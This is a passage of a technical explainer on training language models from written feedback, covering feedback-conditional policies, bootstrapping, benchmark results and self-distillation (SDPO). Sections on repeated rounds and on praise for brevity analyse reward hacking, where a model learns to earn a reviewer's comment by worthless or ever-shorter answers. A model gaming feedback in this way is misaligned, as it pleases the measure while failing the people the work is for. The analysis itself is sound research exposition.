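Many comments also have no natural score, such as "I'm so happy", "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", or praise for one part of an answer mixed with criticism of another. Scores are hard to compare between tasks too. Answers to simple mathematics problems receive praise much more often than answers to difficult programming problems, so a model trained on both may learn mostly from one of the two tasks.

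The complaint about scales applies less to GRPO than to older methods, because GRPO rescales the scores within each prompt's group. A task with scores between 7 and 9 therefore has about as much influence as one with scores between 1 and 3.

A feedback-conditional policy (FCP) can train on a comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" without converting it to a number. But no user will ask for a response that earns this comment, so training on it helps only if the model learns something that also improves its responses when it is conditioned on favourable comments. How much is lost by reducing a comment to a score therefore depends on how the FCP uses the information that the score leaves out.

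### The target distribution

The FCP's target applies the Bayes' rule reweighting from the toy case to any comment $c$:

$$p(o \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o')} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the reviewer comments only on finished responses and so can't guide the model token by token. The FCP is a network trained to approximate the distribution.

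For a favourable comment $c^+$, the target also solves the KL-penalised reward problem mentioned in the comparison with RFT. In that problem, a policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Written as a single sum, this is

$$J(\pi) = -\sum_o \pi(o) \log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)} = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, c^+)\big) + \log Z$$

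where $Z$ is the chance that a response from the reference model receives the comment $c^+$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals the target, so the target is the best possible policy.

In the toy case, $Z$ is 0.47, the original share of responses rated "correct". The target has an expected log-probability of about −0.40 and a KL penalty of about 0.36. Subtracting the penalty from the log-probability gives −0.76, the logarithm of 0.47.

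The same result limits the argument about lost information. For one fixed comment $c^+$, the ideal FCP depends on the reviewer only through $p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$, which is a single number for each response. A developer who knew that number could use its logarithm as a reward and arrive at the same policy. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the reviewer's other comments would not affect the responses the policy gives when conditioned on $c^+$. Richer comments can still help, because they let a user decide after training which qualities to ask for, and because a network trained on limited data may learn something from one comment that improves its responses when conditioned on another.

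### From the target to a training loss

Maximising $J$ means minimising the reverse KL divergence, with the model's distribution first. This requires computing $\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$ for every response the model tries. A human reviewer can write a comment on a response but can't give the probability that they would have written $c^+$.

Luo and colleagues therefore turn to the forward divergence, with the target first:

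$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \sum_o p(o \mid x, c) \log p(o \mid x, c) - \sum_o p(o \mid x, c) \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the weights, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$ over responses from the target. But estimating this average requires samples from the target for a chosen comment, which are hard to get for favourable comments if those are rare.

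They solve this by training on every comment in proportion to how often it occurs. The probability of a comment times the probability of a response given that comment is the probability of the pair, which also equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$. A developer can therefore draw a pair by sampling a response from the reference model and then asking for a comment on it. Averaging $\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$ over these pairs gives the FCP objective stated earlier.

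This is maximum likelihood training, as in SFT, with the comment added to the input. The method doesn't require computing the probability of a comment or sorting comments into good and bad before training on them.

The forward and reverse divergences have the same minimum if the network can represent the target exactly. A real network can't, so the choice of divergence affects which responses it is more likely to produce. The equivalence with a reward problem therefore holds for the ideal solution but doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of training will produce similar models.

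### The offline and online algorithms

In the offline stage, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and a reviewer comments on each answer. The developer then trains a copy of the reference model on records like the one for the list-flattening function. Because the copy starts with the same weights, it at first processes the comment as ordinary text placed before the question.

The online stage, which Luo and colleagues call bootstrapping, repeats four steps:

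1. Choose a favourable comment $c^+$ for each prompt.
2. Sample responses from the current model with $c^+$ in the input.
3. Ask the reviewer for a fresh comment $c$ on each response.
4. Train the model to predict each response given the fresh comment $c$ that it received.

Suppose the model receives the list-flattening request with the comment "correct, efficient and compact", but writes code that fails on deeper nesting. The reviewer points this out, and training pairs the code with that complaint, so the model learns to associate this kind of code with the complaint rather than the praise. If the code does deserve praise, training makes the model more likely to write it when the request comes with praise.

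This change of comment between steps 2 and 4 is essential, because training a model on its own samples with an unchanged input has no effect on average. The gradient here can be worked out for the simple case in which one fixed comment $c^+$ is used throughout (this calculation and the one in the next part are not from Luo and colleagues). Of the samples of each response, a fraction $p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$ comes back with $c^+$, so the first update changes the model's behaviour under $c^+$ in the direction

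$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c^+)\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c^+) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient whose reward is the probability that a response earns $c^+$. Bootstrapping is therefore a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on how often the reviewer repeats that comment. Reviewers who write free text rarely repeat a comment word for word, so in practice the method also relies on the network treating differently worded praise as similar.

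### Repeated rounds weaken the anchor

Assume again a single fixed comment $c^+$, and suppose that each round trains the model until it matches its target exactly. The offline stage gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$. The next round samples from $\pi_1$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its target is $\pi_1$ multiplied by $p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$. After conditioning $k$ times,

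$$\pi_k(o \mid x, c^+) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)^k$$

By the argument used for $J$, this policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)\big] - \frac{1}{k}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward stays the same, and the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model shrinks with every round. The table continues the toy example.

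| Times conditioned on "correct" | A | B | C | Chance of "correct" | Weight of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 | – |
| 1 (offline stage) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 (one online round) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1/10 |

The offline stage and the first online round remove most of the bad response C, so later rounds mainly trade B for A.

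A weaker anchor also gives rare flaws in the reviewer more influence. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless response D once in a thousand attempts, and the reviewer always writes "correct" for it. After the offline stage, D makes up about 0.2% of responses. The ratio of D to A then grows by a ninth each round, because the reviewer approves D every time but A only 90% of the time, and after 51 rounds D is the most common response. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure of quality without producing good responses.

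Real training is less extreme than this calculation, because each round makes only a few small updates and the comments vary. But unlike Quark's loss, the FCP's loss has no explicit penalty to replace the fading anchor.

Online training should also narrow the original range of behaviour. After the first online round, every response in the new training data comes from a model that was asked for good work. If a user then requests a response that deserves a damning comment, the ideal model gives the worst of these attempts at good work, whereas the offline model would have given something close to the reference model's worst.

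### Results in mathematics and general reasoning

Luo and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave each response a remark in the style of an ordinary user, a short professional review and a score from 0 to 10. The main FCP runs used the professional reviews and GRPO used the scores, so both methods learned from GPT-5-nano's feedback. Each online step sampled four responses to each of 2,048 prompts, which required 8,192 new comments.

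| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| RFT | 13.3 | 3.3 | 69.2 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| FCP, offline only | 7.5 | 3.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 25.8 | 9.2 | 75.1 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| FCP with bootstrapping | 25.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

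The offline stage improved the FCP by 1.8 points, and bootstrapping added another 9.9. This fits the researchers' view that interaction matters most in reinforcement learning.

The FCP's final average is 0.3 points above GRPO's, which is too small a difference to rank the methods. A difference of less than half a question on one of the two AIME tests would account for it. The FCP scored higher on three tests and GRPO on two.

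Training settings made a much larger difference. In a separate set of experiments, the default online configuration averaged 35.3. It sampled 512 prompts and made one update per step, while the configuration that scored 38.7 sampled 2,048 and made four. Smaller batches raised the default's score to 37.7, and averaging the loss differently raised it to 36.0. Using a different comment for each response to the same prompt lowered it to 34.1, and using comments in the style of ordinary users lowered it to 32.8. The 38.7 is the highest score among these variants on the same tests used to report it, and Luo and colleagues report no similar search for GRPO. The FCP can reach about the same accuracy as GRPO, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does so as reliably.

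They also tested the mathematics models on IFEval. For general reasoning, they trained models on WebInstruct and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems.

| Training | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.8 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| RFT | 37.5 | 35.2 | 55.0 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
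| FCP, offline only | 38.6 | 35.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 38.8 | 37.2 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| FCP with bootstrapping | 39.0 | 39.1 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

GRPO alone scored 38.5 on IFEval and averaged 43.9 on general reasoning. On IFEval, all the online methods scored within half a point of each other. On general reasoning, the FCP clearly beat GRPO started from the base model but only matched GRPO after RFT, so a good offline stage seems to have mattered more than the choice between comments and scores.

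The two methods differed more in GPT-5-nano's scores than in accuracy. The scores rose quickly for both, but GRPO's rose higher. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the FCP avoids reward hacking, since it reached the same accuracy without optimising for the score. The evidence is consistent with that, but the score also covers rigour, completeness and clarity. GRPO's responses may have been better in those respects, and its higher scores evidently came with little or no loss of accuracy.

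### Asking for good and bad answers

Luo and colleagues checked whether the model used the comments by giving it four different comments on MATH500. They appear to have tested the offline model, because accuracy under praise was 68.5%, almost the same as the offline model's 68.7% and well below the bootstrapped model's 76.5%.

| Comment in the input | Accuracy | Responses containing code | Average length |
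|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise, with a correct conclusion | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and disorganised | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, but slightly verbose with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

The model had clearly learned to adjust its responses to the comments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scored between 76.2% and 77.5% whichever comment it received, and never wrote code. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore doesn't produce this kind of control, although the instruction-tuned model was more accurate throughout.

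Praise raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the base model, while the damning comment lowered it by 46.7. A model that can solve a problem can also write a bad answer to it, but asking for a correct answer doesn't give a model mathematical ability it lacks.

The comments in the last two rows both call the response correct, yet accuracy fell below the base model's 63.8%. In training, GPT-5-nano compared each final answer with the right one, so it should have called a response correct only when the two matched. Given such a comment, an ideal FCP would solve every problem that the base model could ever solve. A real FCP has to start writing before anyone knows whether its answer will be right. It can easily imitate the style a comment describes, but it can only guess which style leads to a right answer.

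This model's use of code seems to be associated with mistakes. Over half of its responses to the damning comment contained code, which suggests that the base model's worst attempts often did too. Asking for a correct response with superfluous code then also elicits habits that go with mistakes, and the word "correct" isn't enough to counteract them, so the response may not fit the comment the user chose.

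### When praise for brevity shortens the answers

Bootstrapping became unstable when the favourable comments included praise for conciseness. The model wrote shorter responses, the reviewer called them concise, and training on those comments made the next responses shorter still. The loss also fluctuated. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the pool of requests, responses grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

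Repeated conditioning explains this. Suppose a model gives nine long responses for each short one, and the reviewer is three times as likely to describe a short response as concise. Asking the model for a concise response then triples the odds of a short one in each round. The ratio of short to long goes from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1 in four rounds, even if the reviewer never prefers extreme brevity. A model that works through problems in writing will eventually lose accuracy if its responses keep getting shorter.

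The instructions given to GPT-5-nano probably made the problem worse. All three examples of a professional review in them mentioned length. One called the solution too long, one called it too verbose, and one praised a wrong solution for being concise.

The episode also weakens the claim that verbal feedback avoids reward hacking. The requested comment acted as a reward, though it was not a number, and the model became better at earning that kind of praise at the expense of the reasoning the praise was meant to encourage.

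### Verifiers, scores and filters in the experiment

Luo and colleagues say that the FCP matches competing methods "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". Their experiment used all three, although the algorithm doesn't require them.

For the offline data, the base model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers discarded every prompt on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong, then kept one right and one wrong response from each of the rest. This filtering requires a way to check the answers, and it changes the distribution that the model learns from. If the base model solves a problem once in eight attempts, correct responses make up an eighth of its output but half of the training data for that problem.

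The reviewer, GPT-5-nano, also had the reference answer to each problem in its instructions, so it could report whether a response was correct without solving the problem itself. The researchers then used its scores to choose the favourable comments that the model would receive in the online stage and in testing. They filtered that pool further, though only lightly, by removing comments about length.

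None of this makes the comparison unfair, since RFT also relied on checked answers and GRPO's scores came from the same informed judge. But it doesn't show whether the method would work without reference answers, where the case for verbal feedback is strongest. Scores are the easiest of the three to replace, because a developer can write a few sentences of praise by hand. Checked answers are harder to replace, because a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would give similar comments on both.

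The experiment is also a weak test of the argument that scores lose information, because the instructions kept most of that information out of the comments. GPT-5-nano was told to summarise each response using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong or how to improve it. The comments therefore describe whether a response is correct, clear, rigorous or concise, much as SteerLM's ratings would, but don't identify specific errors, such as a wrong sign in the third line. The FCP's near tie with GRPO suggests that vague comments are about as useful as a score, but it doesn't show what detailed comments would add.

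*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a later study of a different method, provides better evidence. In one test, the model revised its first attempt after reading either a full critique or a single sentence stating whether the attempt was correct, and was then trained to produce the revised response without seeing the feedback. Full critiques led to better results on logic puzzles and mathematics. However, the critic was a far larger model than the learner, so its critiques could include knowledge that a small judge's score would not contain.

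### Comments never seen together

Luo and colleagues give another argument for mixed comments. A model may almost never write the ideal response, so purely favourable comments are nearly absent from its training data. They suggest that an FCP could still combine the favourable parts of mixed comments to give a response better than any it was trained on. They compare this to an image model that has seen captions about a banana on a table and a man surfing, and can then draw a banana surfing, although no training image showed one.

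An FCP may be able to learn from attempts that RFT would discard. For example, 100 attempts at the list-flattening function might include 39 that are correct but long, 39 that are short but wrong, 21 that are long and wrong, and one that is correct and short. An RFT developer who wants correct, short code can keep only the last one. An FCP trains on 40 examples described as correct and 40 described as short, and might learn what each word means.

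Probability theory permits such a combination. If the reviewer's two remarks, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent once the response is known, then

$$p(o \mid x, c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; \frac{p(o \mid x, c_1)\; p(o \mid x, c_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)}$$

so what the model learns from each remark separately would determine how to respond to both. But nothing in the training loss requires the network to combine them in this way. Luo and colleagues prove that the best solution matches the target only for comments that can occur in the training data. For any other comment, the result depends on how the network generalises.

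The only support for the idea is a diagram and the analogy, and no experiment tests it. The four comments in the control test came from the training pool, so they weren't new combinations. The results under "correct and clear" with superfluous code are discouraging, because the model followed the part about code but did worse on correctness. The analogy may also be too favourable, since a banana and a wave can share a picture without interfering, whereas a shorter solution leaves a model less room to work out the answer.

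Researchers could test this directly by removing every comment that calls a response both correct and concise, keeping those that mention only one of these qualities, and then asking the trained model for both. They would compare its responses with those it gives when asked for each quality alone. They would also need to check that correct, concise responses were more common than in the base model's output.

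### Follow-up work in 2026

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the mathematics results, so the evidence for them still comes from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one simulated reviewer.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, describes the most similar method. It applies feedback conditioning to existing documents, starting in pretraining. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, rated each document on five qualities, including expertise and factual accuracy, and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either the critique or a label from "low" to "high" before the document and trained on the result. At deployment, the model receives a label or a description of high-quality text.

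The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code in its data. Its average score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the GSM8K score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. In another experiment, a partly trained model needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same performance, even counting the computation used to write the labels. The researchers also let the ordinary models use the favourable labels at test time, so better prompting alone does not explain the difference.

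Without a label, the model trained on labelled data performed about as well as an ordinary one. The gain therefore came from using the label to select good behaviour, as the Bayes' rule account predicts, and not from a general improvement caused by training on labels. The gains were much smaller in supervised fine-tuning, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute this to earlier selection, which had already made the data fairly uniform. In the formula, a comment that suits every document equally well leaves the original distribution unchanged.

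Free-form critiques beat the other forms of feedback by 2.6 points on average. Of these results, this one is the most directly relevant to the claim that scores lose information, because the method, like the FCP, conditions on the critique. But the model also learned to predict the critiques during pretraining, so it trained on extra text from a larger model as well as on a richer label. The study also doesn't test bootstrapping, because the documents were not the model's own responses.

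Other teams in 2026 have mostly kept scores and added comments. *MulFeRL* (2026) keeps a verifier and adds verbal feedback on failed attempts, because GRPO alone gives no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a judge that gives both a reward and a comment. The model revises its draft after reading the comment, and GRPO then trains it on both drafts and revisions, so it gets better at using feedback but doesn't need any when deployed. Luo and colleagues also propose combining the two signals, with an empty comment when only a score is available.

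Hübotter and colleagues say the FCP uses feedback as a goal, whereas their own method uses it as information about whether the model has achieved the goal in the prompt.

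## Self-distillation: using feedback in training and removing it afterwards

An FCP needs a favourable comment in its prompt, and self-distillation is meant to remove that need. Its proponents point out that a deployed model usually has to answer before anyone has commented on the answer, so an improvement that depends on feedback is of little use unless the model learns to reproduce it from the prompt alone. Feedback becomes privileged information, which the model has only during training.

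Some feedback is still available after deployment. A coding agent, for example, can run its program and read the error message before handing over the result. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues focus on feedback that is not available then, such as a user's criticism. They also found that practice in using feedback may not improve the first answer. They trained a model with GRPO over two turns, with a critique between its first attempt and its revision. After this training, its first attempts at Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth) were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO without critiques.

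### From fixed instructions to feedback

The method grew out of context distillation. A developer puts useful text in the prompt, such as a long set of instructions, and records the model's responses. The developer then trains the same model to respond the same way without that text. Hübotter and colleagues credit the idea to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) by Snell, Klein and Zhong, although Song and colleagues cite a 2021 use of it.

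Distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher, which is usually a larger model. In self-distillation, the two start with the same weights, and the only difference is that the teacher's input includes extra text. The teacher can therefore outperform the student only as far as the model can already use that text.

Feedback is different for every response, unlike instructions, which stay the same across prompts. An early method from Scheurer and colleagues distils feedback by training the student on revised answers, which the student would not have written itself. Hübotter and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the student's own text.

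### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

Hübotter and colleagues published their algorithm, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples several responses to a prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. The environment gives feedback on each response, such as an error message or a failed test. If another response in the group succeeded, it can serve as feedback too.
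3. The program puts the feedback after the prompt, adds an instruction to solve the original question correctly, and appends the student's response. The model then calculates next-token probabilities at every position of that response. It writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the ones calculated with the feedback in the input.

The loss adds up a reverse KL divergence over the positions in the response:

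$$L_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, o_{<t})]\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the self-teacher's probabilities as constants during training. Without it, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The gradient has the same form as in GRPO, with a different advantage. For any token $v$ that could come next, the advantage is

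$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, c, o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, o_{<t})}$$

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if the feedback makes it less likely. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model sampled in a response, whereas SDPO also gives advantages to tokens the student could have written instead. To save memory, the researchers calculated separate advantages for the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest together. SDPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, as long as the feedback changes the token probabilities.

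### An example in faulty code

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so deleting `+ 1` corrects the code. The probabilities below are invented but follow the pattern in the researchers' illustration, where the advantage is close to zero except near the mistake.

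| Code so far | Possible next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def numbers_up_to_n(n):` | `return` (written) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| `return` | `list` (written) | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| `return list(range(1, n` | `+` (written) | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| `return list(range(1, n` | `))` | 0.08 | 0.85 | +2.36 |
| `return list(range(1, n +` | `1` (written) | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

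Training makes the plus sign less likely and the closing brackets more likely, although the student never wrote the brackets there. It hardly changes the probability of `1`, because once the plus sign is in the text, `1` is the natural continuation even for a model that would have stopped earlier. If this response had been one of three failures in a group of four, GRPO would have given every token in it, including `return`, an advantage of −0.58.

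Training on the feedback in this example would build one user's preference into the answers that everyone gets. The prompt doesn't say to leave out n, and many people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n want n included. An error message is less likely to cause this problem, because any user who ran the same code would get it.

### Keeping the self-teacher stable

The self-teacher changes whenever the student does, which can make training unstable. Hübotter and colleagues slow these changes by using a running average of the student's past weights or by mixing the self-teacher's predictions with those of the original model. On programming problems, the best accuracy within 90 updates was 36.1% when nothing slowed the changes, and that run eventually broke down. The best accuracy was 49.3% with the running average, 50.6% with the mixture and 48.8% with a self-teacher that never changed.

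A frozen self-teacher did almost as well as one that improved during training, so most of the gain in this experiment came from the original model's ability to read feedback. With the improving self-teacher, the student ended up better than the original self-teacher.

### Results against GRPO

The programming benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled responses. Training and evaluation appear to have used the same problems, with half of the tests held back during training. These figures therefore measure how fast the model learned to solve those problems.

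The researchers then averaged SDPO's advantages over each response, so that every token in it received the same value, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the feedback and the finer assignment of credit seem to contribute. Fine-tuning the model on the self-teacher's successful answers, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method, reached only 42.7% and needed twice as many sampled responses.

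Other experiments covered science questions and tool use, with separate training and test questions. The table gives the best accuracy (%) reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: before | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo3-7B-Instruct: before | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
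| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO beats GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, and its average lead across all ten is about three points. Most of that lead comes from Olmo on chemistry, and without it the average is about one point. When the researchers chose the best settings separately for each model and task, GRPO's score for Olmo on chemistry rose to 67.7%, which roughly halved SDPO's lead there.

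In these tasks the environment returned only a score, with no written feedback, and SDPO used successful responses from the same group as its feedback. The table is therefore evidence for learning from a model's own correct solutions. The evidence for learning from comments and error messages comes from the programming test.

SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, though shortening can remove steps that a model needs on harder problems. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and it did worse than GRPO on the small, older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

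### Training on a single hard problem

A further experiment measured how soon the model would find any solution when trained on one problem at a time. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the model without this training and 35.6% for a continuing conversation that kept the feedback in its history.

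The researchers' claim that SDPO needs a third as many attempts refers to the point at which 22% of runs have succeeded. Over the nine problems, the average number of attempts fell only from 2,180 to 1,739, counting each failed run as 2,750 attempts. On eight of the 19 problems in the full experiment, repeated sampling was faster on average than SDPO.

The self-teacher was rarely right. For 15 of the 19 problems, none of the answers it wrote after reading the first round of feedback was correct. It could still help the student without solving the problem because, with this loss, it only has to give better tokens a higher probability at some positions. Many small corrections can eventually lead to a solution.

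### A common formula for three methods

SDPO's advantage has a simple relation to the quantities that FCP and CFT training estimate. Suppose a model is coherent, meaning that all its probabilities come from a single joint distribution over responses and feedback. The probability of a response and its feedback occurring together can then be written in two ways:

$$p(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o) = p(c \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, c)$$

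Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(o \mid x, c) - \log p(o \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x, o) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The left side is the sum of SDPO's advantages over the tokens in the response. The right side is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, which measures how much easier the feedback is to predict once the response is known.

The identity holds in the toy case. The comment "correct" raises the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.383, and the logarithm of 0.383/0.2 is 0.65. The comment has a probability of 0.9 given response A and 0.47 overall, and the logarithm of 0.9/0.47 is also 0.65.

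FCP training estimates $p(o \mid x, c)$ and CFT estimates $p(c \mid x, o)$. In a coherent model, either determines the other once $p(o \mid x)$ and $p(c \mid x)$ are known. A model that can predict a reviewer's comments would then also be able to use a comment to judge which responses to favour, so improving a model as a critic would also improve it as a self-teacher.

*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) proves a version for single tokens. Under its assumptions, a token's advantage is how much that token changes the log-probability of the feedback, given everything written before it. In the code example, the plus sign determines that n will be included, so it is the token most closely related to the complaint.

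### What the feedback refers to

The identity doesn't guarantee that the advantage rewards good responses. In the toy case, response C is called "incorrect" 90% of the time, compared with 53% for responses in general. The comment "incorrect" is therefore more likely given C, and both sides of the identity are positive, at 0.53. Training on that advantage would make C more common because it is so often called "incorrect".

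An ideal FCP would make this mistake as a self-teacher, because it treats the comment as a description of the response it is about to write. Averaging over many comments would not help. The FCP gives A a probability of 0.38 after "correct" and 0.04 after "incorrect". Weighted by how often each comment occurs, these probabilities average to 0.20, which is A's original probability, so a student trained towards that average would not change.

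SDPO avoids the problem by presenting the feedback in the self-teacher's prompt as a comment on an earlier, unsuccessful attempt and asking for a correct solution. The self-teacher then predicts a new response that takes the comment into account. The identity still holds for a coherent model, but $p(c \mid x, o)$ is now the probability that this comment on an earlier failure preceded a response like $o$, whereas CFT estimates the probability of the comment as a review of $o$ itself. The three methods use the same formula for different relations between the comment and the response.

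### Showing the self-teacher the attempt

The formula changes again if the self-teacher's prompt includes the attempt that the feedback is about. Call this attempt $a$. For a coherent model, the left side then becomes

$$\log \frac{p(o \mid x, a, c)}{p(o \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x, a)}{p(o \mid x)} + \log \frac{p(c \mid x, a, o)}{p(c \mid x, a)}$$

SDPO scores the same text that the feedback is about, so $o$ and $a$ are identical. The first term on the right is the effect of having that text in the input, regardless of the feedback. Language models tend to repeat what is in their input, so this term is usually positive, even for a wrong answer. The second term is the effect of the feedback, which must outweigh the first term for the student to learn to avoid the mistake. The original identity is therefore only an approximation when the self-teacher has seen the attempt, and a poor one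 when the model has a strong tendency to copy its input.

Hübotter and colleagues measured this effect. When the self-teacher's prompt contained test results and a correct solution, its new code got the same test results as the original attempt 10.1% of the time. Adding the attempt to the prompt raised this to 30.0%. A student trained with the attempt in the teacher's prompt gave less varied answers and scored 44.5% on LiveCodeBench after 60 updates, compared with 48.3% for a student trained without it.

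The standard prompt therefore leaves out failed attempts. When the self-teacher scores a successful attempt, however, the prompt includes that attempt, labelled as the correct solution. Copying probably helps here because it makes the successful text more likely, much as a positive reward would.

Real language models aren't fully coherent. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) lists conditions that such log-ratios must meet to come from a single joint distribution. One is that the final probabilities can't depend on the order in which the information arrived. A language model can easily violate this condition, because its response may change when two comments in its prompt are swapped.

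### Problems with the advantage as a reward

Even in a coherent model, a token can predict the feedback without being useful. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* gives an example in which the signal was nearly uniform across the response and rewarded generic tokens as much as ones specific to the problem. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) analyses Qwen3-4B's answers to competition problems and finds that the signal favoured tokens that took a shortcut to the answer and penalised deliberation. This is a possible cause of the loss of reasoning ability that some researchers report.

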